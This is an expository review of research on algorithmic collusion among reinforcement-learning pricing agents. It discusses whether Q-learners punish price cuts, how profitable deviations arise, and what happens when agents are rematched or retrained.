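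The last two rows matter more for retraining. In those rows, more than half of the forced cuts made money, yet the firms still earned over half of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. So prices can stay well above the competitive level even where the rival's reaction usually fails to deter a simple cut. Retraining one agent has a better chance of working in such a market, because a price cut is often already profitable. Whether the agent finds that cut, and whether prices then stay lower, depends on what the rival does next.

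### Agents that take turns

In the market above, both firms set their prices at the same time, which competing shops rarely do. Klein (2020), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, had two Q-learners take turns. They sold identical products, so the cheaper seller made all the sales, and they chose from seven prices between 0 and 1. When both charged the monopoly price of 0.5, each earned 0.125 per period. A firm that undercut to the next price down, 1/3, could earn 0.222 until its rival moved.

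Each agent's state was only its rival's current price. An agent needed no other memory to react to a price cut, because the low price was still in force when its turn came.

After 500,000 periods, 667 of 1,000 pairs had reached a Nash equilibrium with profits above the competitive benchmark, and 241 of these charged the monopoly price. Klein forced one agent in each of the 241 pairs to cut its price. The agents undercut each other for several periods and then returned to the monopoly price, and the agent forced to deviate lost money overall. In each run the price jumped back in one step, but the average across runs rose gradually because the jumps came at different times.

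The deviator's loss is weaker evidence than it looks, because Klein tested only pairs that were already in a Nash equilibrium, where by definition no deviation can raise an agent's profit. The path of prices after the cut is more informative, because it shows that the pairs return to the high price after a price war.

With 25 prices instead of seven, the agents hardly ever reached an equilibrium. Most fell into a cycle in which they undercut each other in small steps until one raised its price sharply and the undercutting began again. The same agent raised the price each time and bore the cost, while the other benefited. Klein found that the agent with the higher profit was playing a best response and the other was not. In a cycle like this, it would matter which agent the operator retrained. The agent with the lower profit could find a better strategy, which might break the cycle, while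 the other already has the best strategy against its current partner.

### Faster learners

If firms changed their prices once an hour, 1.5 million periods would take about 170 years. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel object that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to a firm's objective. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested whether a more modern method could reach collusive equilibria sooner.

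The method, soft actor-critic, replaces the table with neural networks. One network (the critic) estimates each price's value, and another (the actor) uses those estimates to choose prices. An observation about one price also changes the estimates for similar prices, so learning is faster than when each update changes a single cell. The agents could choose any price within a range close to the Q-learners', and they maximised their average profit per period without discounting the future.

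Frick trained 100 pairs for 50,000 periods each, or about six years of hourly prices. The average profit gain was about 0.30, and individual pairs ranged from 0.10 to 0.60. The average is far below the Q-learners' 0.85 and below Frick's benchmark of 0.40 for firms that choose prices at random.

To test for retaliation, Frick froze the networks, removed the randomness from the agents' choices and forced one agent to make the most profitable one-period cut. The cut lost money in only 36 per cent of cases. Deterrence did not grow steadily with training. The share of cuts that lost money was 41 per cent after 10,000 periods, when prices were still near the competitive level, and 29 per cent after 30,000.

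The deviation gains were tiny, however, with a median of 0.0029 per cent and a mean of 0.06 per cent across all the tests. This is only weak evidence that the agents were close to an equilibrium, because two features of the test keep the numbers small. Frick averages the gain over 100 periods, which shrinks any one-period gain a hundredfold. Prices were also fairly low before the cut. By the demand formula, two firms with a profit gain of 0.30 both charge about 1.56, and the best undercut from there raises a firm's profit by only about 1 per cent for that period, compared with 10 per cent from a price of 1.78. A small gain from a single cut is therefore little evidence of what an agent could earn with a different long-run strategy.

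Frick also repeated the cut for five periods in the cases where a single cut had lost money. The repeated cut still lost money in 83 per cent of these cases and gained only hundredths of a per cent in the rest. With three agents instead of two, the average profit gain was about 0.25, and the share of unprofitable cuts fell to 30 per cent.

When the cut lost money, the rival responded with a low price for one period. The two agents then matched each other's price and raised it together in small steps until they reached the old level. They remembered only the previous period's prices, so they could not count how long a punishment had lasted, but they didn't need to because each matched pair of low prices led to a slightly higher pair. Frick notes that prices recover this way only if both agents raise them. A retrained agent that kept its price low could therefore stop the recovery, although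 the test does not show whether doing so would be profitable.

Some pairs could also leave the high price without any retraining. In one run that Frick mapped in detail, the two strategies had a second stable point near the competitive price. The agents returned to the high price after a small cut, but stayed at the low price after a large one.

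## Was the rival's price cut a punishment, and would a better deviation have paid?

A rival that cuts its price after being undercut may have learned to punish. But the undercut also takes the pair to a state that the rival rarely visited late in training, and the price its table gives for that state may just happen to be low. The rival's response to a forced price cut looks much the same in both cases. The difference matters to an operator who retrains one agent, because accidentally low prices may leave that agent a profitable deviation that a well-designed punishment would rule out.

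Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tried to separate the two explanations. They trained 1,024 pairs for two million periods each in the 15-price market, froze the strategies, and began by repeating the original test. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, by 0.30 on average. In 1,006 pairs both agents then returned to their old prices or cycle. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore accept the pattern but dispute what it means. They use "punishment" as economists usually do, to mean a rule that responds to departures from a set path and makes those departures unprofitable.

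### The rival also cuts its price after a price rise

In the next test, one agent had to raise its price to the monopoly level for a single period. For a pair that normally charges 1.78, the demand formula implies that this raises the rival's profit that period from 0.323 to about 0.395. Yet in 960 pairs the rival responded by cutting its price to about 1.51, and both prices then recovered just as they do after an undercut.

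Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already observed price wars after price rises. They also found that agents may settle on outcomes that are worse for them than the competitive equilibrium, and penalise departures from those too. In such cases the agents have no profit above the competitive level, so the price cut can't be a way of protecting it.

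Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) replied in *Algorithmic collusion* that a reaction to price rises is compatible with genuine collusion. An agent using a grim trigger strategy, for example, returns to the competitive price after any departure from the collusive price, upwards or downwards. But they found it puzzling that agents would learn this by trial and error. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept the point about grim trigger. The price-rise test therefore doesn't rule out punishment, but it does show that the rival's reaction doesn't depend on whether the other agent's move hurt it.

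### Why the rival goes to about 1.55

The low price may be left over from early training. *Artificial Collusion* calculates that the best price against a rival that picks among the 15 prices at random is 1.583, whatever happened in the previous period. The agents of Calvano and colleagues start with tables whose values assume this kind of rival, and they do most of their exploring while the rival is still choosing largely at random. An agent that has learned little else about a state would therefore charge about 1.58 in it.

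The original results fit this explanation well. Calvano and colleagues forced price cuts in pairs whose shared price ranged from 1.62 to 1.97, and reported the rival's reaction as a percentage. Rivals that started at 1.62 cut their price by 4 to 8 per cent, and those that started at 1.97 cut theirs by 17 to 21 per cent. Converting the reported percentages into prices shows that rivals almost always went to somewhere between 1.5 and 1.6, whatever their starting price.

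Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested finer price grids, keeping the training time and the range of prices the same. The average price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. On the two finest grids, nearly every pair ended up at the same level. An index of 0.24 corresponds to a price of 1.58, which is again the best price against a random rival. With 200 prices, the table has eight million cells, so an agent can visit fewer than a third of them in two million periods. These agents may have learned little beyond how to play against random prices.

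If so, the argument from small cuts is much weaker. When Calvano and colleagues forced one agent to make a small price cut, both agents then made much larger cuts, which they took as a sign of punishment. They added that the forced agent seemed to anticipate the punishment, since it lowered its price again while its rival's last price was still high. Both observations also follow if each agent's table lists a price of around 1.55 for most off-path states.

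A rival's leftover price can still deter simple price cuts, even though it didn't develop for that purpose. If most unfamiliar states lead to a few periods of low profit, a patient agent will learn a low value for a price cut that leads to one, and will keep its current price.

### Nearly every state leads back to the old prices

When both strategies are frozen, each of the 225 states leads to exactly one next state, so play eventually settles into either constant prices or a repeating cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs (89 per cent), Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found only one such outcome, which play reached from all 225 states. These pairs therefore return to their old prices after an undercut, a price rise or any other disturbance.

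To find out how much of this comes from training, they filled the tables of pairs of agents with random numbers and disturbed these pairs in the same way. The random pairs had 3.4 resting points on average, but they still returned to their earlier prices in 70 per cent of trials. Trained pairs returned in 99 per cent of trials, took about 5 periods instead of 14, and were more likely to return to a high price. Training therefore makes the return faster and more reliable, but untrained strategies also return most of the time.

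Calvano and colleagues had found a similar share of sessions in which every state leads back to the high price, and took it as a sign that the agents had learned to restart cooperation. The two studies agree on this finding, but it doesn't help much in choosing between their interpretations. A return to the high price from every state is expected under a stick-and-carrot punishment scheme, and is also quite likely without punishment.

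### Agents facing a partner that punishes for ever

If the agents understood retaliation in general, they should avoid provoking a partner that retaliates permanently. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each of their 2,048 agents with a grim trigger program. Play started at the cooperative price, which the program would keep charging until the agent undercut it. Within four periods, 1,577 agents (77 per cent) had undercut the program, and they never returned to cooperation. Against a set of nine scripted partners, some punishing and some not, the average price index was only 0.155.

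The 77 per cent figure is less damning than it looks, because the agents' strategies were frozen and they couldn't learn from the punishment. Pairs also settle on many different prices, so any single starting state is unfamiliar to most agents. An agent that settled on 1.78 and is put in another state will probably charge the fairly low price that its table lists there, which grim trigger treats as a betrayal. The test is good evidence that the agents don't bring a general rule about retaliation to a new partner, but weaker evidence about how they respond to the partner they trained with.

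Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also compared the agents' reactions with the best reply for a single period, which rises steadily with the rival's price. They held each agent's own price at the level it had settled on and looked up its response to each of the rival's 15 possible prices. The rank correlation between these responses and the best replies averaged 0.18, where 1 means that the two always rise together, and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84 across agents. This suggests that off-path replies are rather haphazard. It is weak evidence against punishment, though, because a punishing strategy needn't follow one-period best replies either. Grim trigger, for example, charges the same low price after every departure, however large.

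A table with one row per pair of last prices can hold a punishment rule. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed this by writing two such rules by hand. The first charges the competitive price whenever the rival's last price was below some threshold, and otherwise cooperates. The second punishes permanently, because once its own last price is the competitive one, it keeps charging that price. Its own price thus records that the rival has cheated. Both rules worked as intended when a scripted rival undercut them for five periods. The table's format therefore doesn't explain the absence of clear punishment rules, although Q-learning might still be unable to find them in the training time available.

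### The same price pattern without an equilibrium

*Artificial Collusion*, by Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, shows with a small example that a forced price cut can be misleading. Two firms can charge only the competitive price or the monopoly price, and they remember only the last period. Both charge the monopoly price except after a period in which firm A alone charged the competitive price.

If an experimenter makes firm A cut its price, A earns 0.368 that period. Both firms then charge the low price for one period, earning 0.223 each, before returning to the high price. With a discount factor of 0.95, A's two periods are worth 0.58, compared with 0.66 at the high price. The cut lost A money, and firm B appears to have punished it. But neither firm reacts when B cuts its price. B could charge the low price in every period and earn 0.368 each time instead of 0.3375, so the two strategies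 are not an equilibrium.

Testing firm B as well would reveal the problem in this example. But with 15 prices and deviations that can last many periods, there are too many possibilities to test them all, and a researcher who tests only a few can miss the profitable one.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel also trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners in the two-price market. In 41 per cent of runs, both agents learned win-stay lose-shift, a strategy of charging the high price after both charged the same price and the low price after their prices differed. This is punishment in the economists' sense, because an agent that undercuts gains 0.03 and then loses 0.11 in the next period, when both charge the low price. Both agents learned grim trigger in another 2.4 per cent of runs and always charged the low price in 3.6 per cent. In the remaining 53 per cent or so, their final strategies were not in equilibrium.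 Across all runs, both agents charged the high price about three quarters of the time, so punishment equilibria can account for only part of the high prices.

*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) also uses a simplified market and finds that the most successful Q-learners learn win-stay lose-shift. It seems that Q-learners can learn to punish when the market is simple enough, but whether they do so in the market with 225 states is still in doubt.

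A forced price cut can reduce an agent's profit even when its rival doesn't react. In the experiments in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021), each agent chose from five prices and could see only its own last price. Average prices were still closer to the monopoly price than to the competitive price. When Courthoud forced one agent to undercut, its rival couldn't see the cut and kept its price. The undercutting agent then lowered its price further and earned less for a few periods before its price climbed back. Courthoud calls this self-punishment. The loss came entirely from its own old strategy, which an operator would replace when retraining the agent.

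### Are the high prices a failure to learn?

Some critics have argued that agents may keep prices high because they haven't discovered that undercutting pays. The economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes studied agents that sold identical products and either couldn't remember past prices or cared only about current profit. Collusion can't be an equilibrium for such agents, yet their prices settled well above cost. Prices fell to the competitive level when the agents also updated their estimates for prices they hadn't charged, using what those prices would have earned.

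Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza explain how two agents can get stuck in this way. Their agents play a prisoner's dilemma without memory, so each should learn to defect. But each agent updates only its estimate for the action it has just taken. When both defect, both do poorly, and their estimates for defection fall together until cooperation looks better. Both then switch to cooperation at about the same time, and later switch back. As a result, neither gets much experience of defecting while its partner keeps cooperating, which would teach it to defect. These linked errors can sustain some cooperation without any threat of punishment. Banchio and Mantegazza find that this happens only when the agents rarely explore at random. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin also point to insufficient exploration as a cause of what they call seemingly collusive outcomes.

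In their 2023 reply, Calvano and colleagues argue that the results of Asker, Fershtman and Pakes depend on optimistic initialization, a way of exploring that is popular in computer science. The agents started with estimates that were far too high for every price, and always charged the price that currently looked best. They therefore kept trying each price until another looked better, and never went back to earlier prices at random.

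Calvano and colleagues compared the two ways of exploring in a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. With random exploration, agents without memory ended up at a price of about 1.07, the lowest available above cost. Agents that remembered the last period also priced competitively if they were impatient, but earned more than 80 per cent of monopoly profits if they were patient enough. With the inflated starting estimates, prices were high even when agents hardly cared about the future. When the researchers forced one agent to cut its price, the other retaliated only in the high-price pairs that had explored at random.

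This is probably the strongest evidence for the punishment reading. If agents had merely failed to notice that undercutting pays, it would be odd for high prices to require both memory and patience. But the comparison shows only that reactions to past prices help keep prices up. The leftover low prices off path described above could do this too, since only an agent with memory and patience would learn to avoid them. Calvano and colleagues also checked the reactions with forced cuts, but these can't show whether a longer and cleverer deviation would have paid.

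### What the best deviation would earn

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso answered that question by computing each agent's exact best response to its frozen partner, starting from the prices the agents had settled on and taking any retaliation into account.

The usual one-period undercut was unprofitable in 946 pairs (92 per cent). On average it gained 0.035 at once and lost 0.208 afterwards, a net loss of about 0.17. The best plan, however, raised an agent's discounted profit by an average of 17.5 per cent (median 16.2 per cent, maximum 93.7 per cent), which is about 1.1 for an agent that earns about 0.32 per period, or 6.4 in total. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response, and in only one pair were both doing so.

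A gain this large could come from unequal prices or from steering the partner. If both agents charge 1.78 and the partner never reacts, the best undercut earns 0.355 per period instead of 0.323, which is only 10 per cent more. Unequal pairs offer larger gains. When one agent charges 1.85 and the other 1.70, the first earns 0.252, and could earn about 0.32 by undercutting a partner that stayed at 1.70. An agent might also be able to steer its partner into states where the partner charges more than before, and this would work every time against a frozen partner.

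The training method may have inflated the gains somewhat. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained their main group for a fixed time and restarted each pair from a random state every 10,000 periods, whereas Calvano and colleagues let each pair run without interruption until its strategies were stable. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs by Calvano and colleagues' method, the average gain was 10.4 per cent. Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that profitable deviations don't arise only because training stopped early.

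Even 10.4 per cent is far above the 0.2 per cent that Calvano and colleagues reported. They concluded that trained agents leave very little to exploit, "no matter how smart the opponent is". Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two studies measured different things. As they read it, Calvano and colleagues' 2020 method lets an agent change its price once, in a state that settled play reaches, and then returns the agent to its old strategy.

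| What the agent may change | Source | Effect on its discounted profit |
|---|---|---|
| One period's price, to the best undercut | Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | A loss in 92% of pairs |
| One period's price on path, to whichever price pays best | Calvano and colleagues, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read them | An average gain of 0.2% |
| Its whole strategy | Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | An average gain of 17.5%, or 10.4% in the five pairs |

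On this reading, the figures are compatible. Let $A(s,p)$ be the amount an agent gains by charging $p$ once in state $s$ and then following its old strategy. The total gain from a new plan is the discounted sum of these amounts along the path that the plan takes:

$$V^{\text{new}} - V^{\text{old}} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \delta^t A(s_t, p_t).$$

Only the first term in the sum has to come from settled play. After that, the plan can stay in states that settled play never reaches. Calvano and colleagues found that the average loss from not choosing the best price in those states was 1.8 per cent. With a discount factor of 0.95, the weights $\delta^t$ add up to 20, so a plan that gains an average of 0.9 per cent per period gains about 17.5 per cent in total, and one that gains 0.5 per cent gains about 10 per cent. Small mistakes in many rows of the table can therefore add up to a large gain for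 an agent that keeps exploiting them.

It is not entirely clear from the 2020 article which calculation Calvano and colleagues performed. They write that they solved a system of linear equations, which supports the narrower reading, because the equations are linear only if the agent's later choices are fixed in advance. Otherwise each equation contains a maximum. But they also describe the result as a comparison with the best response to the rival's strategy, and their claim about smart opponents would need the full calculation. If they did the full calculation, the two studies contradict each other, because Calvano and colleagues found both agents playing best responses on path in half of their sessions, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found this in one pair out of 1,024. Someone could settle this by computing both measures on the same strategies.

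The most plausible view for now is that the agents' reactions deter short undercuts but not the best long ones. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso similarly call the deterrence incomplete. In their abstract they go further and describe prices as high because deviation is never tried, which is too strong if it means that agents never undercut each other during training. In the main settings of Calvano and colleagues, each agent tries each price in each state about 20 times through random exploration alone. However, most of these trials happen while the partner is still behaving randomly, so the agent learns little from them about how to exploit the strategy the partner eventually settles on, and by then the agent has almost stopped exploring.

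Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the result resembles a self-confirming equilibrium. Each agent's estimates are right for the states that the pair keeps visiting. They may be wrong in other states, but the agent never visits those and so never corrects them.

### Why a retrained agent might not come back

This changes the prediction for retraining. An agent that starts exploring again while its partner is frozen gets long experience with the partner's final strategy, which it lacked the first time. The agent may well find a better plan if one exists, and then its own reward gives it no reason to return to its old behaviour. Turning learning back on with very little exploration is less likely to work, because the agent would mostly repeat the prices it already charges.

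Courthoud tested this directly by freezing one of two agents that had settled on high prices and restarting the other's exploration from the beginning. The retrained agent learned a more profitable strategy, both when agents saw only their own past prices and in the standard version, where the partner could react. When the partner always charged the competitive price, retraining didn't change the agent's strategy. Courthoud proposes using this contrast to detect collusion, since the retrained agent can exploit only a partner that charges high prices. The experiments used only five prices, but their results agree with the exact calculations for 15.

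An operator might also change how the agent learns. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor as a game between two designers. The researchers simulated a million combinations of settings in a market with seven prices, and included the profits that agents earned while learning. When each designer's settings were the best reply to the other's, prices were only slightly above the competitive level. Prices were highly collusive only when at least one designer could have earned more by changing its own settings. So an operator who tunes one agent only for that agent's profit may move it away from collusion without intending to.

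More exploration doesn't always lower prices, because if the partner's rule rewards cooperation, a thorough learner will discover that too. According to *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Simple Rule-Based Pricing*, a reinforcement learner facing a simple fixed pricing rule can learn to cooperate fully because the rule gives it a stable environment. When the products are close substitutes, the same pairing produces cycles of undercutting instead.

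Even an agent that permanently abandons the collusive price may not help buyers much. Its most profitable plan against a frozen partner could be to keep the partner's price high while charging somewhat less. Suppose the partner stays at 1.78 and the retrained agent moves to 1.62. The retrained agent's customers pay less than before, but still about 10 per cent more than the competitive price, and the partner's remaining customers save nothing.

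## What happens when a changed agent meets partners that are frozen, or still learning?

Pairing agents that had settled on high prices with other partners shows how much of the convention each agent keeps with a new partner. If each had learned a general strategy for keeping prices high, the new pair should keep them high too.

### Frozen agents with new partners

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso formed 2,000 random pairs from their frozen agents and calculated the long-run price from each of the 225 starting states. The average price index fell from 0.669 with the old partners to 0.134 with the new ones. This corresponds to a price drop from about 1.78 to 1.53, compared with a competitive price of 1.47. In 7.4 per cent of the new pairs, prices were below the competitive level.

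Agents from pairs that had settled on the same price did no better, with an index of 0.138. If two agents that always charged 1.78 with their old partners meet when both last prices were 1.78, both will keep charging it, because each table still lists 1.78 for that state. But few other states now lead back to 1.78. Each old pair returned to its price from nearly every state because the responses in its two tables together led back to it, and tables from different pairs don't combine this way. An operator who swaps in an agent from another market with the same price may therefore see no change until something moves the pair off that price.

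The average of 1.53 isn't a typical price, because the new pairs' prices cluster partly at 1.43, the lowest on the grid, and partly in a wide band above it. Two firms lose profit when their prices are far apart, even if the average price stays fairly high. For example, if one charges 1.43 and the other 1.97, the price index is 0.50, but the demand formula gives an average profit of 0.222, about the same as at the competitive price. This may be why Luo and colleagues found that most of their randomly paired strategies earned less than the competitive profit over the first 100 periods.

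### Overfitting to a training partner

Eschenbaum and Zahn had already found in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* that collusion breaks down when trained agents leave their training environment, and that prices tend towards the competitive level. A later version of their work, with Filip Mellgren as a third author, attributes this to overfitting. A program overfits when it learns the peculiarities of its training data so closely that it does badly on other data. Here, the training data are one partner's prices, and a new partner's prices lead the agent to rows of its table that it has hardly updated since the early, random phase of training.

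In the later version, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe it, the agents chose from 20 prices. Strategies paired across training runs that differed only in their random numbers returned to competitive prices on average. But when each agent could see only its own last price, collusion survived the change of partner.

The restriction shrinks the table from 400 states to 20, which leaves less room for overfitting. It also works for a more mechanical reason. Once such an agent stops exploring and updating, its next price depends only on its own last price, so it charges the same sequence of prices whoever its partner is. This also means it can't react when its partner undercuts it. Courthoud's retrained agent learned to exploit a partner with this limited view, so these high prices can survive rematching and still be easy to end by retraining one agent.

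### When both agents keep learning

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues rematched their agents, switching off random exploration but letting both agents keep updating their tables. The average profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, then rose again. The new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the time that the original training took, at a profit gain somewhat below the original. When the researchers turned exploration back on, the agents returned to the original level.

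Agents that never explore can still find a new high-price pattern, because an agent that always picks the highest-valued price in a row of its value table will switch to another price if that value falls far enough. Calvano and colleagues observed that the agents first kept trying prices that had worked well with their old partners but no longer did.

Suppose an agent earned 0.32 per period with its old partner, so its table values the prices it likes at about 0.32/0.05 = 6.4. With its new partner, it gets stuck in a state where both charge a low price and each earns 0.22. After one period there, the cell it used moves to

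$$0.85 \times 6.4 + 0.15 \times (0.22 + 0.95 \times 6.4) = 6.385.$$

If the second-best price in that row has a value of 6.3, the agent will switch to it after seven such periods. The new price leads to another state, where the same thing can happen again. A constant pair of prices can last only if it earns about 5 per cent of the cell's value each period, since the value otherwise keeps falling. Competitive profits can sustain a value of only about 4.5. An agent whose table is full of values near 6.4 will therefore abandon low-price patterns many times before it settles on one, and it may reach a high-price pattern first.

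This account is an inference from the update rule, but Luo and colleagues report evidence consistent with it. They rescaled the values in trained tables without changing which price ranked first in any row. The highest value matched monopoly profits in one version, competitive profits in another, and the midpoint between them in a third. Agents then faced a range of rivals whose tables were on the same scale. For one fast-learning type of agent, the average profit gain was 0.41 with the high values, 0.34 with the middle ones and 0.27 with the low ones. Agents with the low values hardly updated their strategies, so the researchers added some random exploration. An agent with lower values is more likely to stay at low prices, because the profits it earns there are closer to those its table predicts.

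Chica and colleagues' proof that Q-learners can lock in a high price gives two conditions that together are enough to stop this kind of search once exploration has ended. First, the high price has the highest value in every firm's table, both in the current state and in the state where all firms have just charged it. Second, in that latter state, no other price has a value in any firm's table above what the firm would earn by charging the high price forever. At the monopoly price of 1.925, those earnings are 0.3375/0.05 = 6.75.

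The second condition is needed because of the falling values described above. If an agent's table lists 7.2 for the monopoly price and 7.0 for a lower one, the monopoly price's value will fall towards 6.75 as the agent charges it, and the agent will switch to the lower price once that value drops below 7.0. If both conditions hold, every firm charges the high price from then on.

Since both conditions must hold for every firm, retraining one agent can be enough to move the market off the high price. But the proof doesn't show where the market goes next, and it could settle at another high price.

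A replacement agent's starting table could matter too. Chica and colleagues prove that if all firms start with randomly filled tables, the tables alone may be enough to lock in a high price. But their result requires the learning rates over the whole exploration phase to add up to less than 0.25, and at the usual rate of 0.15, two periods of exploration exceed that limit.

Eschenbaum and Zahn found that updating brings collusion back, with or without exploration, but only in the environment where the agents are currently learning. This held even after agents had learned in several environments in turn, so relearning doesn't turn a pair-specific convention into a general skill. Changing partners again should therefore lower prices again, at least until the agents relearn.

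### How long the lower prices last

How much buyers gain from a change of partners depends on how often firms change their prices. Luo and colleagues convert periods into calendar time using Amazon's pricing tool, which updates prices every 15 minutes. At that pace, 3,000 periods take about a month and 10,000 take about three months. They put the return of collusion in earlier rematching experiments at roughly 40,000 periods. The same arithmetic gives these times for slower markets:

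| Periods | What the number refers to | Prices change every 15 minutes | Every hour | Every day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | Luo and colleagues' shorter test | 1 month | 4 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | Their longer test | 3 months | 14 months | 27 years |
| 40,000 | Return of collusion after rematching | 14 months | 4.6 years | 110 years |
| 1.5 million | Original training of a pair | 43 years | 171 years | 4,100 years |

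Rematching might thus give buyers on an online marketplace lower prices for about a year. In a shop that changes prices once a day, Q-learners would recover too slowly for it to matter, so they would effectively be frozen.

These times depend heavily on the learning method. Some of Luo and colleagues' agents used a learning rate of 0.5 instead of 0.15 and returned to high profits within 10,000 periods. A firm could also retrain its agent in a simulation of the new rival, which would take far less time than learning from live prices.

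### Which agents would firms choose to deploy?

In the rematching experiments so far, the researchers decided how the agents would learn. In practice, each firm would choose how its own agent learns, knowing that the agent will meet an unfamiliar rival. Luo and colleagues studied which choices would be stable if each firm cared only about its own profit.

Training 500 pairs of Q-learners produced 1,000 strategies. Each strategy received two scores, its profit with its training partner and its profit against a best-responding opponent. A strategy does well on the second score if even a clever, selfish opponent prefers to cooperate with it.

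Tit-for-tat is a strategy of this kind. Win-stay lose-shift can fail the test, although two agents that both use it will cooperate. Suppose a petrol station plays win-stay lose-shift, posting the high price only after a day on which the two prices matched. A rival that always posts the low price earns 15, then 5, then 15 again, because the first station returns to the high price after each day of matching low prices. The rival averages 10 a day, the same as from cooperating, but it gets the larger payment first. With a discount factor of 0.95, its earnings are worth 203, compared with 200 for cooperation. The first station averages only 3.5 a day.

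The result depends on the payoffs. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel found many agents playing win-stay lose-shift in the two-price version of the pricing market. In that market, the same trick would average about 0.296 per period, less than the 0.3375 from cooperating, so a best-responding opponent would cooperate.

Luo and colleagues sorted their strategies into three groups:

- "Robust colluding" strategies were in the top third on both scores.
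- "Colluding" strategies were in the top third with their training partner but in the bottom third against a best-responding opponent.
- "Less colluding" strategies were in the bottom third with their partner and in the middle third against a best-responding opponent.

Each firm had ten options. It could pick a group and one of three learning rates (0.5, 0.05 or 0.005), or a randomly filled table with the fastest rate. The researchers simulated the options against each other for 10,000 periods and looked for equilibria among the firms' choices.

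When both firms had a unit cost of 1, one equilibrium was for both to pick a colluding strategy with the fastest learning rate, which led to a profit gain of about 70 per cent. In another equilibrium, each firm chose at random between that option and a robust colluding strategy, picking each about half the time. The profit gain was then about 50 per cent. So firms that choose selfishly, and whose agents have never interacted, can still end up with high prices after three months.

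The 70 per cent figure describes play over stretches of 100 periods. Over the whole run, these agents earned an average of about 0.28 per period, a profit gain of only about 50 per cent, which would fit a pair that spent some of the time at lower prices. The equilibrium also depends on which learning rates are available. When Luo and colleagues repeated the exercise with only the two colluding groups and five rates between 0.3 and 0.7, robust colluding strategies replaced the colluding strategies in the equilibria, with a profit gain of about 40 per cent.

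Over a single month, firms in equilibrium chose the slowest-learning robust strategy 83 per cent of the time. Two agents using this strategy earned about 0.24 per period, barely more than the competitive 0.22.

In these results, exploitable strategies generally did better when they learned fast, because they could adapt before they lost too much, while robust strategies did better when they changed slowly. A firm with a robust colluding agent therefore has good reason to leave it nearly frozen. An agent retrained for profit beside such a partner would probably return to high prices, since cooperating is close to the best response to that partner. Most of the agents that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined, however, were exploitable to some degree. Beside an exploitable partner, a retrained agent would have more to gain by leaving the convention, but the partner's owner would want the partner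 to learn fast.

### Unequal costs

Collusion did not last when one firm's unit cost was 1 and the other's was 0.8. In equilibrium, the low-cost firm always chose a less colluding strategy, usually with the slowest learning rate. The high-cost firm chose slow-learning strategies from the two colluding groups, mostly from the robust one.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to the low-cost firm's stronger incentive to undercut. It makes more on every extra sale and has less to lose if high prices collapse. Moving from competition to monopoly prices would raise the low-cost firm's profit per period from 0.31 to 0.44, or about 42 per cent, and the high-cost firm's from 0.17 to 0.30, or about 76 per cent. Lower costs seem to weaken collusion even when the firms' costs are equal, since profit gains were also lower when both had a cost of 0.8.

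Calvano and colleagues got a very different result. The profit gain was still 76 per cent when one firm's cost was twice the other's. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to letting each firm choose its own strategy, whereas Calvano and colleagues gave both agents the same learning settings. That is plausible, but Calvano and colleagues' agents also trained together for as long as they needed, while the others had not trained together before and had three months to adapt.

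If Luo and colleagues are right, it matters which firm's agent an operator can retrain, because the low-cost firm's agent has more reason to abandon the high price and not return to it.

### Retraining one agent instead of swapping partners

In a rematched pair, both agents have learned to charge high prices, and neither has been trained to stop. When an operator retrains one agent, by contrast, a changed agent meets its original partner.

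This could make the remedy weaker or stronger than rematching suggests. Frozen agents paired with strangers charge low prices because their strategies don't fit together, whereas an agent retrained beside its old partner can learn how that partner behaves and may keep some of the high prices. But rematched agents that go on learning both start with tables full of high values, which probably helps them find a new high-price pattern. An agent retrained from scratch might start with lower values and settle on lower prices.

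In Courthoud's experiment, one agent retrained profitably while its old partner stayed frozen. This is closer to what an operator would do than the rematching experiments are, but none of these experiments shows what happens if the old partner starts learning again in response.

The closest evidence comes from Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023), in *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*. They trained three kinds of Q-learner, each with a similar partner, then replaced the partner with an "attacker". The attacker is a program that tries prices, records how the frozen Q-learner replies to each, and uses this record to calculate the most profitable cycle of prices. Against a Q-learner modelled on those of Calvano and colleagues, it needed about 1,460 periods to visit every pair of prices it could reach, which would take about two weeks if prices changed every 15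 minutes. The attacker then earned 0.363 per period, while the Q-learner earned 0.229. In two other markets, where the cheaper seller took all the customers, the Q-learner earned nothing.

Rocher and colleagues then let the Q-learner retrain, and it regained high profits. Retraining one agent can therefore work well for its owner when the agent is losing money because its partner has changed. But when the two took turns, with the Q-learner retraining and the attacker then recalculating its strategy, their profits slowly fell overall. Repeated retraining may therefore lower high prices when a single round doesn't, although profits can also fall because prices are badly matched, which helps buyers less.

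If the rival will retrain its agent as soon as it loses money, the attacker's owner can train the attacker to raise both firms' profits instead of only its own. When Rocher and colleagues gave the attacker this goal, both firms earned 0.255 per period in the market modelled on Calvano and colleagues' work. This reduced the attacker's profit by almost a third, but it also gave the rival less reason to intervene. So a frozen partner that can't punish anyone may still keep a retrained agent's prices high, if the agent's owner expects the partner's owner to react.

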